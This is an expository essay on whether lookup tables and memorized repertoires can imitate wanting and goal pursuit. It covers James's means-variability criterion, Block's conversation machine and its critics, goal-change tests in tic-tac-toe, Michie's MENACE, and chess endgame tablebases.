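# Lookup tables and memorized repertoires that imitate flexible goal pursuit

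## Wanting something and reaching it by different means

Means-variability, which some writers call plasticity, is the capacity to reach the same end by different actions when circumstances differ or an obstacle appears. Many philosophers and psychologists treat it as what separates wanting something from merely reacting. A blink protects the eye, but the person who blinks need not want anything. Someone who goes out for milk, finds the shop shut and walks on to the next one plainly wants milk. However, a large enough lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible situation with a response, would also produce different actions in different circumstances. Whether a system that ran on such a table could want anything is a question in the philosophy of mind, while experiments can partly answer how far rats, musicians and trained networks rely on something like one.

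### The filings and the lover

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890; 1918 printing), William James gave the classic account of reaching a fixed end by varied means. Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it and stick. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against the card forever, though a short trip round its edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo wants Juliet as the filings "want" the magnet, and with nothing in the way he goes to her in just as straight a line. But if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds some other way round. The lover's end is fixed and he may change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it leads to the end depends on accidents. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped at the top of an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds its way down and round the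 rim. He concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is the sign that a mind is present.

James also reported a case that poses a problem for the criterion. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wipes the acid off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cited, argued that a mere trigger mechanism could not do this, because a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun does not go on to fire the other when the first is empty. James repeated the argument without vouching for it. In his next chapter he described the wiping movements of a frog with only its spinal cord left as almost as regular as a jumping-jack's, and he warned that an observer who judged only by the appropriateness of an act would credit every reflex with intelligence. A spinal cord could behave much as this frog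 did by following a two-row table that uses the right foot first and then, if the irritation continues, the left.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses this criterion. It defines desires as internal states that steer a system toward specific ends even when something disturbs or redirects it, and for its purposes the appearance of such states is enough.

### Desire as a disposition to act

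The most widely held account of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is the action-based theory. In its simple version, to desire *p* is to be disposed to act so as to bring about *p*, where *p* is a state of affairs such as having a yellow mango. A disposition covers what an agent would do as well as what she does, so someone who has run out of mangoes and cannot face a trip to the store still wants one, provided she would get one if it were less trouble.

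This version counts too much as desire. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, but she has no desire to stutter. Most defenders therefore prefer to say that to desire *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring about *p*. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes a similar version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which someone who desires *p* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if her beliefs were true.

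Because the definition mentions belief, it implies that a person's means will vary with what she believes. Janet goes to the fridge if she thinks there is a mango in it, to the store if she thinks there isn't, and to a friend if she thinks the store is closed. The woman's stutter doesn't vary with her beliefs in this way, and telling her of an easier way to stutter would change nothing. Critics of the theory object that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may find himself serving that way, though he doesn't want the fault. Others point to desires that no action could serve, such as the desire that pi be a rational number. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, judgments of goodness, attention or learning.

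Jonathan Bennett gave a more explicit reason for excluding reflexes. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he allowed that one can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 68 degrees, but a single mechanism accounts for everything it does, closing the switch at 66 degrees and opening it at 70. Bennett held that where one mechanical generalization covers the behavior, it should replace talk of wanting. Under this rule, which he called the unity condition, we may credit an animal with wants only if some class of its behavior falls under one description in terms of a goal and under no one mechanical description. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly fails if a simple causal link ties the fly's position to the tongue's movement. An animal that gets food by running, digging, swimming or keeping still, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound, very probably passes.

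Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett replied that if one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, there is little intuitive support for saying the creature wants them, but if many kinds of clue set off that movement, the creature already meets his condition for wanting. He treats the difference as one of degree, and at the far end he accepts behavior that "utilizes thousands of different mechanisms". A long list of separate stimulus-response links also fits that description, at least if each link counts as a mechanism.

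### The wasp that repeats herself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the stock example of an animal whose routine only looks purposeful. The wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there, goes in to inspect, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this once happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless cleverness, and Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

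The evidence is much more mixed than the story suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report forty repetitions in 1879. But when Fabre tested another colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on an American *Sphex* and saw the wasp abandon the inspection on each of three days, on the last day after seven repeats. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reports Fabre's and the Peckhams' results in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the anecdote harder to check.

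Later results were still mixed. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that jams in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards, and Walter Teschner had earlier found that some digger wasps go inside to turn round. Many wasps do loop, but that is not enough to show that insects in general run fixed routines.

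Breaking the loop does not show that the wasps had worked anything out, either. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the second colony and suggests that its wasps may have followed higher-level if-then rules about when to skip a step. On that view, the flexible wasps differ from the stubborn ones in having a slightly longer list of rules.

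### Two drivers

The same suspicion applies to much cleverer animals. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) describes a way to tell a stimulus-response link from a goal, using the example of an animal that screams when a dark patch appears in the sky. A researcher can test whether the scream is a fixed response by keeping the patch and varying everything else, and whether it is more than that by looking for other triggers. As more and more different sights and sounds prove to set off the scream, it becomes more reasonable to replace dozens of separate links with one explanation, that each occasion gives the animal evidence of a predator and it wants its companions safe. This explanation is simpler and predicts new cases, but the animal might actually have the dozens of links.

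*Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes a study from Edward Tolman's laboratory in which rats learned to swim through a maze to food. The experimenters then put in a raised floor, so that the rats had to wade. After a single run the rats did as well as before, although wading and swimming require quite different movements. The rats therefore can't have been relying on a stored sequence of swimming strokes, but they may have stored a sequence of turns, which they could carry out by either swimming or wading.

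*The Road to Wanting* contrasts a driver who memorizes turns ("sharp left at the gas station") with one who learns the street map and plots routes. Suppose the memorizer has also learned which turns to take for every possible combination of closed streets between home and work. The map-reader has memorized no routes. When he meets a barrier, he pictures the streets, considers where each would take him and picks one that leads to work. Whatever streets are closed, the two drivers take the same turns, so a passenger could not tell them apart by the route.

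This case distinguishes two readings of James's mark. One is counterfactual breadth, the range of situations, including ones that never arise, in which a system would still act so as to reach the end. Both drivers have it in full. The other is on-the-spot means-end computation, which means choosing an action, at the time of acting, by using a representation of the end and of what each action would bring about. Only the map-reader does this. The memorizer relies on retrieval, which means producing a stored response because the present situation matches the one it was stored for. Somebody once worked out her detours or found them by trial. Means-end work done in advance and then stored is called offline computation.

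A town with only thirty streets that might close has more than a billion possible combinations of closures (2 to the power 30), and an ordinary driver who learns routes by rote will know routes for only a handful. Changing the destination therefore helps separate this driver from one who reads a map. The map-reader sets off for the hospital at once, while the memorizer has learned only routes to work. Psychologists test animals in the same way. They change the goal, its value or the rules, and see whether behavior adjusts at once, without new learning. This goal-change test quickly exposes a memorizer who knows only a few routes, but one who had also learned every detour to every destination would pass.

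### Policy and mechanism

The two drivers share a policy, the complete mapping from situations, including the history so far, to actions. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that assigns each state a probability for each possible action. The psychologist Allen Newell described the same thing when he said that one could treat the whole mind as "one big monster response function" from an organism's total past to its future actions. A policy doesn't specify the mechanism, which is how the system gets from situation to action. The system may look the action up, search for it, or do some of each.

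Even Romeo can look rigid when he is described as a policy. A list of every history he might have had, with what he would do after each, never changes, and "wall, so climb" is just one of its entries. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the general point that a policy that always gives the same action for the same input can be viewed as adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or as a fixed function. A list could describe the filings as well as Romeo, so calling him flexible and them rigid has to rest on something else, perhaps the breadth of their behavior or the mechanism that produces it.

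The distinction also applies to the evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two kinds of test for goal-directedness, behavioral and mechanistic. Behavioral tests sample the policy, and most situations remain untried however many an experimenter tries. Mechanistic tests examine the inside of the system, for instance by estimating from a network's internal activity whether it is pursuing a goal. Theories of mind divide along a similar line. The dispositional theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey are concerned with how a system would act across possible circumstances and require no particular inner structure. Representational theories also require internal representations.

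### Tables of answers and tables of steps

The word "table" causes a good deal of confusion because it covers two very different things. The memorizer's list is a whole-situation table, in which each row pairs a complete situation with an action. A step table is much smaller. Each row gives the next small operation for one combination of the machine's internal state and the single item it is reading, and the machine uses the same few rows repeatedly.

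A vending machine that Ned Block described, and that Bennett discusses, is a tiny step table. It has two states. In state 1 it gives a Coke for a dime, and a nickel moves it to state 2. In state 2 it gives a Coke for a nickel. The machine needs no row for every sequence of coins that customers have ever inserted, since its state carries the one relevant fact about the past. (Block called state 2 a low-level analog of a desire for a nickel. Bennett replied that the machine never does what it "thinks" will get it a nickel, so nothing about it resembles wanting.)

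A step table can do far more if it has a memory that it can write on as well as read. A Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, has this design. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols, which it reads and rewrites one square at a time. Three rules are enough to add one to any binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it reads a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the next 0 to a 1, and stops with 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

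A whole-situation table for the same job needs a row for every number. Numbers of up to twenty binary digits take 1,048,576 rows, and each further digit doubles the count. A number longer than the builder allowed for has no row. The three rules handle numbers of any length because the machine works out the answer on the tape, so no rule has to contain it.

A step table could also drive the way the map-reader does. With the street map and the destination on the machine's tape, suitable rules could trace routes outward, strike out those that meet a barrier and settle on one that remains. That would be on-the-spot means-end computation in the full sense, even though every step consisted of finding the right row. Other rules could make the machine search a stored list of detours and copy out the matching one, which would be retrieval. So finding that a system follows a table of rules does not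 show that it only retrieves its actions. That depends on whether the rows hold steps or finished answers. In Block's better-known example, an imaginary conversation machine, all the rows hold finished answers.

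## Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the behaviorist definition of intelligence, which holds that whether something is intelligent depends only on what it does and would do. By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, which a dull person has as much as a clever one. He defended a view he called psychologism, which holds that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. Such systems would share a policy but differ in mechanism, as the memorizing driver and the map-reader do.

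### The definition

Block started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart. As a definition of intelligence, the test depends too much on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking stock questions about them, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that behaviorists could say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning minds.

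He also replaced dispositions with capacities. Someone who is paralyzed or pretending to be stupid is not disposed to answer sensibly, but could if their body worked or they chose to. The improved definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be." This capacity also seems hard to fake. A person who feels no pain might pretend perfectly to be in pain, but it is harder to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block uses his machine to show how it could.

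### Strings, trees and Aunt Bertha

A keyboard has a finite number of keys and a person can type only so fast, so there are finitely many conversations that two parties could type in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists them all and stores in a machine those in which the second party makes sense. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and it produces every later reply only by matching and copying in the same way.

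Block then gave a tidier version. The programmers write one sensible reply to each remark the judge could open with. Under each reply they list everything the judge might type next, write one reply to each of those, and continue until the replies cover the full hour of the test. A conversation is a path down this tree. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers could answer as one person, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, she is called Aunt Bubbles. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she suggests asking her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

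The tree is a whole-situation table in which each row pairs the conversation so far with a finished reply. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched such a machine in 1956 and thought it would satisfy Turing's definition without matching our usual idea of thinking. Block was harsher, holding that his machine has the capacity the definition describes but "the intelligence of a toaster." If he is right, the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

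### The robot

People show what they want at least as clearly through bodily action as through conversation. Block argued that programmers could in principle give a robot the same kind of table, with whole histories of sensory stimulation instead of typed remarks and movements instead of replies. Light, sound and pressure seem to vary continuously, so he had to show that the number of such histories is finite.

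He gave two reasons. First, if a surface over your sense organs rounded off every value, passing on .11 instead of .111, for example, then with fine enough rounding neither your mind nor your behavior would change. The second reason, on which he relied more, was an imaginary case in which Martians act and think much as we do, but their eyes work like movie cameras, and each frame is a grid of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent just because they had such eyes. Yet a grid of a given size allows only finitely many pictures, and a given stretch of time allows only finitely many sequences of pictures, so programmers could in principle list them all.

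Such a robot could be sent to buy milk. If it has walked to the shop and found the door open, the matching row lists a step through the door. If the door was locked, a different row lists a turn toward the next street. Other rows cover a second shop that has sold out, a flooded road, and a neighbor who offers a spare carton. The programmers chose every movement so that the robot gets milk whenever a person could have, and it varies its path as freely as James's Romeo.

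This makes the robot more important than the conversation machine for the question of wanting. The robot has full counterfactual breadth for as long as its table lasts, but it does no means-end computation as it acts, because nothing in it represents milk or compares what different movements would bring about. The programmers did all of that computation in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes thought it impossible, for all practical purposes, that a machine could have enough different organs to act in all the contingencies of life as reason makes us act. Block's robot has a row for each contingency, though Descartes may still have been right that such a machine is impossible in practice.

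### How fast the table grows

Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily," that 10^15 of these are meaningful. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This is an upper limit on the length of the machine's list, since it includes conversations in which the replies don't fit the remarks.

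The tree is much smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply. If half of the 100 sentences are the interrogator's, the tree has about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, branches. In general, if the interrogator can say any of N things at each turn and the conversation lasts k turns, the programmers must write

N + N^2 + ... + N^k

replies, and when N is large nearly all of them belong to the last term. If they store r alternative replies to each remark instead of one, the number of complete conversations is (rN)^k. Each extra turn multiplies the table by N, or by rN, and doubling the length of the conversation squares it. A machine that worked out its replies would need a fixed program and a record of what the parties had said, and that record grows only in proportion to the length.

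The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a less simplified count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If the judge may type any 500 characters, there are about 10^989 possible inputs at each turn. Restricting the judge mostly to the 10,000 most common words reduces this to about 10^367. With 50 exchanges, the tree then has about 10^18,350 branches. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently a slip in multiplying the exponents.) The volume of the observable universe is only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle.

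The robot's table would be far larger than these. If its Martian eyes had only 1,000 dots, each on or off, and took in ten frames a second, each frame would be one of 2^1000 pictures. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so the number of visual histories would be about 10 to the power 10.8 million. McDermott adds that the programmers would have to work out which histories were physically possible, including the noise of a passing jet or the shots of anyone who challenged the robot to ping-pong.

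### What a machine too big to exist can prove

Block replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because a definition of a concept has to hold in every possible case. No universe, even one with different physics, contains a married bachelor, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. If intelligence were simply the capacity to respond sensibly, no universe could contain an unintelligent thing with that capacity, so one coherent description of such a thing refutes the definition. The argument does not refute a definition that includes how the responses are produced, or the claim that everything in our universe that responds sensibly to whatever one says is in fact intelligent. It also assumes that the machine is unintelligent, which the machine's logical possibility does not establish. Critics who deny that assumption are making a separate objection.

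In 1981 Block was reluctant to concede that the machine was physically impossible. He suggested that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answered that the holographic principle, a result from the physics of gravity, limits the information in any region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. On that principle, the accessible universe holds about 10^120 bits. With 10^15 possible remarks per turn, a conversation would have that many branches after eight turns. In a later chapter, Block calls the machine "only logically possible, not physically possible."

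Critics have tried to build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search, and Daniel Dennett suggested to Block an amended definition on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids such growth. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He added that the definition is ambiguous. If a system need only postpone the growth for long enough to get through the test, a trimmed version of his machine might count as intelligent. If it must avoid the growth altogether, humans might not count, because our own thinking may only postpone it. He also thought that a computer could avoid the growth and still not think, if it imitated a person by applying a theory of that person's psychology,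 but he has since told Shieber that this claim goes too far.

Shieber accepts the amendment and argues that conversation can test for it. He agrees with Block that passing a test doesn't logically entail intelligence, but says it can give a statistical proof, as throwing darts at random can show how much of a board is red. If an agent can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it will handle more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(-k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So a long run of successes shows that the agent can handle at least half of them. A memorizer would have to store that half, and the storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. English carries roughly one bit of information per character. Even if the universe could hold 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure,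 about 670 characters of questioning, or under a minute of speech, would be too much for a memorizer. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be too much. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post on a later paper, Shieber lowered the limit to a few seconds.

The calculation assumes a judge who might ask anything. A judge who keeps to topics the programmers expected can't expose a small table, as Shieber recognizes in discussing rigged demonstrations. The calculation also rules out only pure memorization. Block described a hybrid with relatively few trees and a bag of ELIZA-like tricks, which might do as well as most people do when bored and inattentive. McDermott doubts that any short list of tricks would make much difference to a number like 10^17,500, and regards the search for better ones as ordinary research in artificial intelligence. But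 any physically possible system that handles very many situations must compress them somehow. It may work out how to reach its goals as it goes, apply general rules that don't refer to a goal, or adapt a modest stock of stored answers.

A related objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last, because the machine has no rows beyond that point. Block answered that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An opponent can say that a person with unlimited memory and steady motivation could go on forever, and Block grants that this may be so. But that response depends on distinguishing memory and motivation from the mechanisms of language, and a behaviorist may not appeal to those. The reply works against behaviorism, but a real difference remains, because the table only covers conversations up to a fixed length, while a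 person's limits may come from memory or motivation rather than from the ability to converse.

### Whose intelligence?

One natural explanation of what is wrong with the machine is that its cleverness belongs to its programmers. Block considered the objection that the same would be true of any artificial intelligence. He replied that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even though it came from the parents. But when his machine makes a pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that exact pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

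Block compared the machine with a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once we know his method, his play is no evidence that he is intelligent. Block distinguished the machine from a two-way radio, which also relays someone else's intelligence. A reply over the radio requires the person at the other end to hear the question, but the machine replies without any signal from the judge reaching its programmers, so it has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks.

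McDermott denies that this difference matters. He first imagines an actor who plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, which is obviously cheating. Next, a crowd of very fast actors records a reply to each of the judge's possible next remarks, so the judge hears a recording made one turn earlier. The actors then work two turns ahead, then three, until they record replies for the whole hour before the judge sits down. McDermott sees no length of delay at which the judge stops talking to actors. He concludes that a table written by thinking beings is not a fair example of a machine.

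Block argues in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort." It lacks richness, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Block admits that he can't say much more about richness, but he thinks he doesn't need to, just as we wouldn't need a theory of life to reject a definition that implied paper clips are alive. He also accepts that Martians who reasoned by methods quite different from ours would still be intelligent. He objects only to the particular way this machine works.

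Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the appeal to inner processing. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows it to be unintelligent, so the example supports a version of behaviorism. Following Wittgenstein, he writes that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. The typewritten machine's linguistic behavior is odd in some ways, since it can't comment on this morning's news unless someone rewrites its tree, and it can't talk about anything in the room. Block's reply to the point about news was that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. The robot is a harder case for Ben-Yami because its rows cover sights and sounds, so it can talk about what is going on around it. Its behavior would be as good as a person's until its table ran out.

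### Compiling a mind into a table

McDermott's main argument is against the claim that the table is unintelligent. He assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, apart perhaps from conscious experience. The program stores beliefs, including that her husband's name is Herb. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its beliefs, updates them and waits for the next remark. McDermott then transforms the program with two techniques that programmers use to speed up software. He replaces the loop with its steps written out one after another, and he computes in advance anything that doesn't depend on unknown input. He writes a separate branch for each of the 10^367 remarks that the judge might make first. Inside a branch, the remark and the beliefs are both known, so the reply can be computed in advance. He repeats this for each later remark until the end of the hour.

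The result is equivalent to Block's table. The program no longer has a store of beliefs, and "Herb" now appears in an enormous number of separate branches. Its behavior never changed. McDermott asks at what step the program stopped being intelligent and finds no plausible candidate. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had. He suggests that people think otherwise because they compare the small lookup routine with a person who looks up square roots without understanding them, when they should compare the person with the whole system.

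This argument has two problems. First, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that nothing changed. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, though no single strand made the difference. Second, to fill in each reply, the transformation has to run the part of the model that reacts to the judge on that remark. If running the model counts as thinking, then the thinking happens while the table is being compiled, once for every conversation that could occur, and none of it happens when the judge types. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless," but they consist partly in running the program whose mental states he is willing to grant. His complaint about the actors would then apply to his own table, which passes on the model's replies after a delay. The compiled table doesn't settle the question on which he and Block disagree, which is whether a system that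 only retrieves the results of past thinking thereby thinks.

### Does the robot want milk?

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and extending it to desire requires a further premise. He says in a footnote that his machine has no mental states, which would include desires, but his arguments are about thought and reason. On one account he finds plausible, intelligence is a property of a whole system whose beliefs, desires and other states change one another, and respond to the senses, in certain ways. On that account, a creature could have a desire but not be intelligent, because its states didn't interact in those ways.

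Whether the robot wants milk depends on the theory of desire. On the simple action-based theory it does, even though its movements come from a table. If wanting also requires acting on beliefs, the answer depends on what a belief is. The robot can believe that a shop is closed on a dispositional theory, but not on a representational one, because nothing in the table both stands for the shop and is used whenever the shop is relevant.

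Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued in 1957 that no list of dispositions could define a want. A person who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if he recognizes it as ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse, and these conditions involve further mental states. McDermott replies that for an agent with a limited lifetime and a finite number of possible inputs, the list could be completed in principle, though it would be unimaginably long. A behaviorist could then say that such an agent wants something, but this wouldn't show that the rest of us mean the same thing by wanting.

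The goal-change test doesn't distinguish the robot from the map-reader either, because the robot has a row for any news that reaches it through its senses, like a driver who had memorized every detour to every destination. Altering the system from inside would reveal the difference. If the map-reader's destination is stored in one place, an engineer who changed it from "work" to "hospital" would change every route the map-reader then chose, including detours around barriers that nobody had foreseen. The robot has no such place, so to send it out for bread the engineer would have to rewrite the rows one at a time.

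## Tables that play tic-tac-toe and chess endgames perfectly

Block's conversation machine could not fit in the universe, but people have built tables that play small games perfectly. Tic-tac-toe and the last stages of chess have few enough positions for a computer to list them all, so we can compare a player that looks up its moves with one that works them out, and see where they differ.

### Two players and a reversed rule

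Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay on the risks of AI systems that pursue goals, compares two imaginary tic-tac-toe players. One reads the board and the rules and finds its move by minimax, a standard method for two-player games. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every board. They play identically until someone reverses the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. In this simplest form of the goal-change test, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player, Shah writes, will lose to "any opponent with half a brain."

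Minimax first gives each finished board a payoff for the player (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), then works back toward the present board. On the player's turn, a board is worth as much as the best board the player can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the board the opponent can move to that is worst for the player, because minimax assumes the opponent will choose that one.

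In one tic-tac-toe position, X has the top left, top middle and bottom right squares, and O has the middle left, center and bottom middle. It is X's turn, and three squares are free. Under the usual rule, X wins by taking the top right, which completes the top row. If X takes the middle right, which blocks O's row, O blocks X and the game ends in a draw. If X takes the bottom left, O completes the middle row and wins.

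Under the reversed rule, X loses at once by taking the top right. X also loses by taking the middle right, because O can safely take the bottom left, which leaves X only the top right. Taking the bottom left now gives X a draw. O can't take the middle right without completing a row and losing, so O takes the top right, and X fills the last square without making a row.

| X's move | Value to X, usual rule | Value to X, reversed rule |
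|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | −1 |
| Middle right | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 |

The table's entry for this board lists the top right, so under the reversed rule the table player completes three in a row and loses. To correct the minimax player, a programmer only needs to swap two payoffs, so that three in a row is worth −1 to the player who makes it and 1 to the other. The same search then finds the right move on every board. Correcting the table requires checking every entry, and the player who moves first can face about 300 essentially different boards. Some of the stored moves are good in both games, but identifying them requires solving the reversed game first.

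For Shah, saying that an agent pursues a goal means that one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve the goal. Anyone who predicted that the table player would try to win would be wrong as soon as the rule changed. One could say instead that it is trying to follow its table, and that prediction would never fail. Shah wants to exclude goals of that sort, though he admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

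### A table that also reads the rule

The comparison somewhat favors the minimax player, because it receives the rules as well as the board and the table player receives only the board. If a programmer fixed the payoffs inside the minimax program and gave it no way to update them, it too would keep completing rows and losing after the rules changed.

Suppose a card beside the board shows which rule is in force, and each row of the table gives the move for one combination of card and board. The table now needs a second set of rows, which someone can fill in beforehand by running minimax with the payoffs swapped. For the board above, the row for the usual card lists the top right and the row for the reversed card lists the bottom left. When an examiner turns the card over, the table player changes its move at once, without new learning, and passes the test. The table is still small, at about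 600 rows, and Shah remarked in the comments that the original was "not that giant."

The same method works for any finite set of goals. For each goal and situation, the builder stores the move that a player who computes its moves would make. With n goals and S situations, the table has n × S rows, and it matches the computing player on every test that the set allows. Passing a finite set of goal changes therefore does not logically prove that a system computes how to reach its goals when it acts. The proof has the same form as Block's, with the goal treated as part of the situation.

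Such tests can still give strong evidence, because the number of possible goals grows quickly even in a small game. Tic-tac-toe can end in 138 ways, counting boards that differ only by a rotation or reflection as one. If a rule can make each ending a win, a loss or a draw for X, there are 3^138, or about 7 × 10^65, possible rules. A table with separate rows for each rule would need about 2 × 10^68 rows, whereas a minimax player would need only the 138 payoffs for the current rule. A builder who stored rows for a trillion trillion rules would cover fewer than one rule in 10^41. So if an examiner chooses the rule at random after the builder has finished, a player that keeps passing is almost certainly not reading separate rows for each rule. An examiner who only reverses the winning condition gets much weaker evidence, because any builder could have anticipated that.

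Passing a test with an unforeseen rule doesn't show that the player searched through possible moves. In reversed tic-tac-toe, where three in a row loses, the opening player, X, can never lose if it takes the center and then always plays directly opposite O's last move. X can't complete a line through the center because O takes one end of each, and X can complete an outer line only after O has completed the one facing it. A player following this recipe would need neither a table of boards nor any representation of winning and losing. Somebody would have had to discover the recipe, but the player would only copy O's moves to the other side of the board.

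A failure can also mislead, because it may mean either that the system stores finished moves or only that the part of the system that chooses moves never received information about the change.

### A table made of matchboxes

In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a tic-tac-toe table whose rows improved with play, called MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine). His *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) describes the device. MENACE played first, and each position it could meet had its own matchbox with a drawing of the board on the front. Michie counted 287 such positions after merging rotations and reflections. Chalkdust's *Menace*, a magazine article on the machine, gives the number of boxes as 304.

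Each box held colored beads, and each color stood for a free square. On the machine's turn, the operator shook the box for the current position and tilted it forward, and the color of the first bead to reach the front gave the move. Boxes for the opening move held four beads of each color, and boxes for later moves held three, two and finally one. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from every box used in that game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen color to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

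The box for the board described above would start with three beads, one for each free square. If the machine played the bottom left and lost, the operator would remove that bead, and the machine could never make the move there again. If it instead played the top right and won, four of the box's six beads would be top-right beads, so it would make the winning move two times in three. If the rule were then reversed and the operator began to reward the machine for the new game, it would still draw a top-right bead two times in three on its next visit. It would have to lose that way four times before the box had no top-right beads left. MENACE would adjust to the new rule only through new learning, so it would fail the goal-change test.

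A table with a row for every situation can still give bad moves in some of them. Michie played the machine's first tournament himself, and after about twenty games it was drawing steadily. But an expert opponent steers play into a small part of the game, and the boxes for the rest still hold their initial beads. A machine trained only against an expert could therefore play that expert well and lose to a weaker player who made unusual moves. Michie noted that learning against random play is far harder and slower because it covers more of the game. When he and a colleague simulated the machine on a computer against a random opponent, neither of two runs reached faultless play. He blamed this on rewards so strong that the program settled too early on poor moves.

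The operator of MENACE has to look at the finished game and decide whether to add or remove beads, because nothing inside the machine represents a win.

### Working backward from checkmate

Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but when only a few pieces remain, a computer can list every position. An endgame tablebase records the result of each one under perfect play by both sides, usually with the number of moves needed to reach that result. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions Richard Bellman and Ken Thompson as early proponents of the idea. Programs usually build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from the end of the game and works backward.

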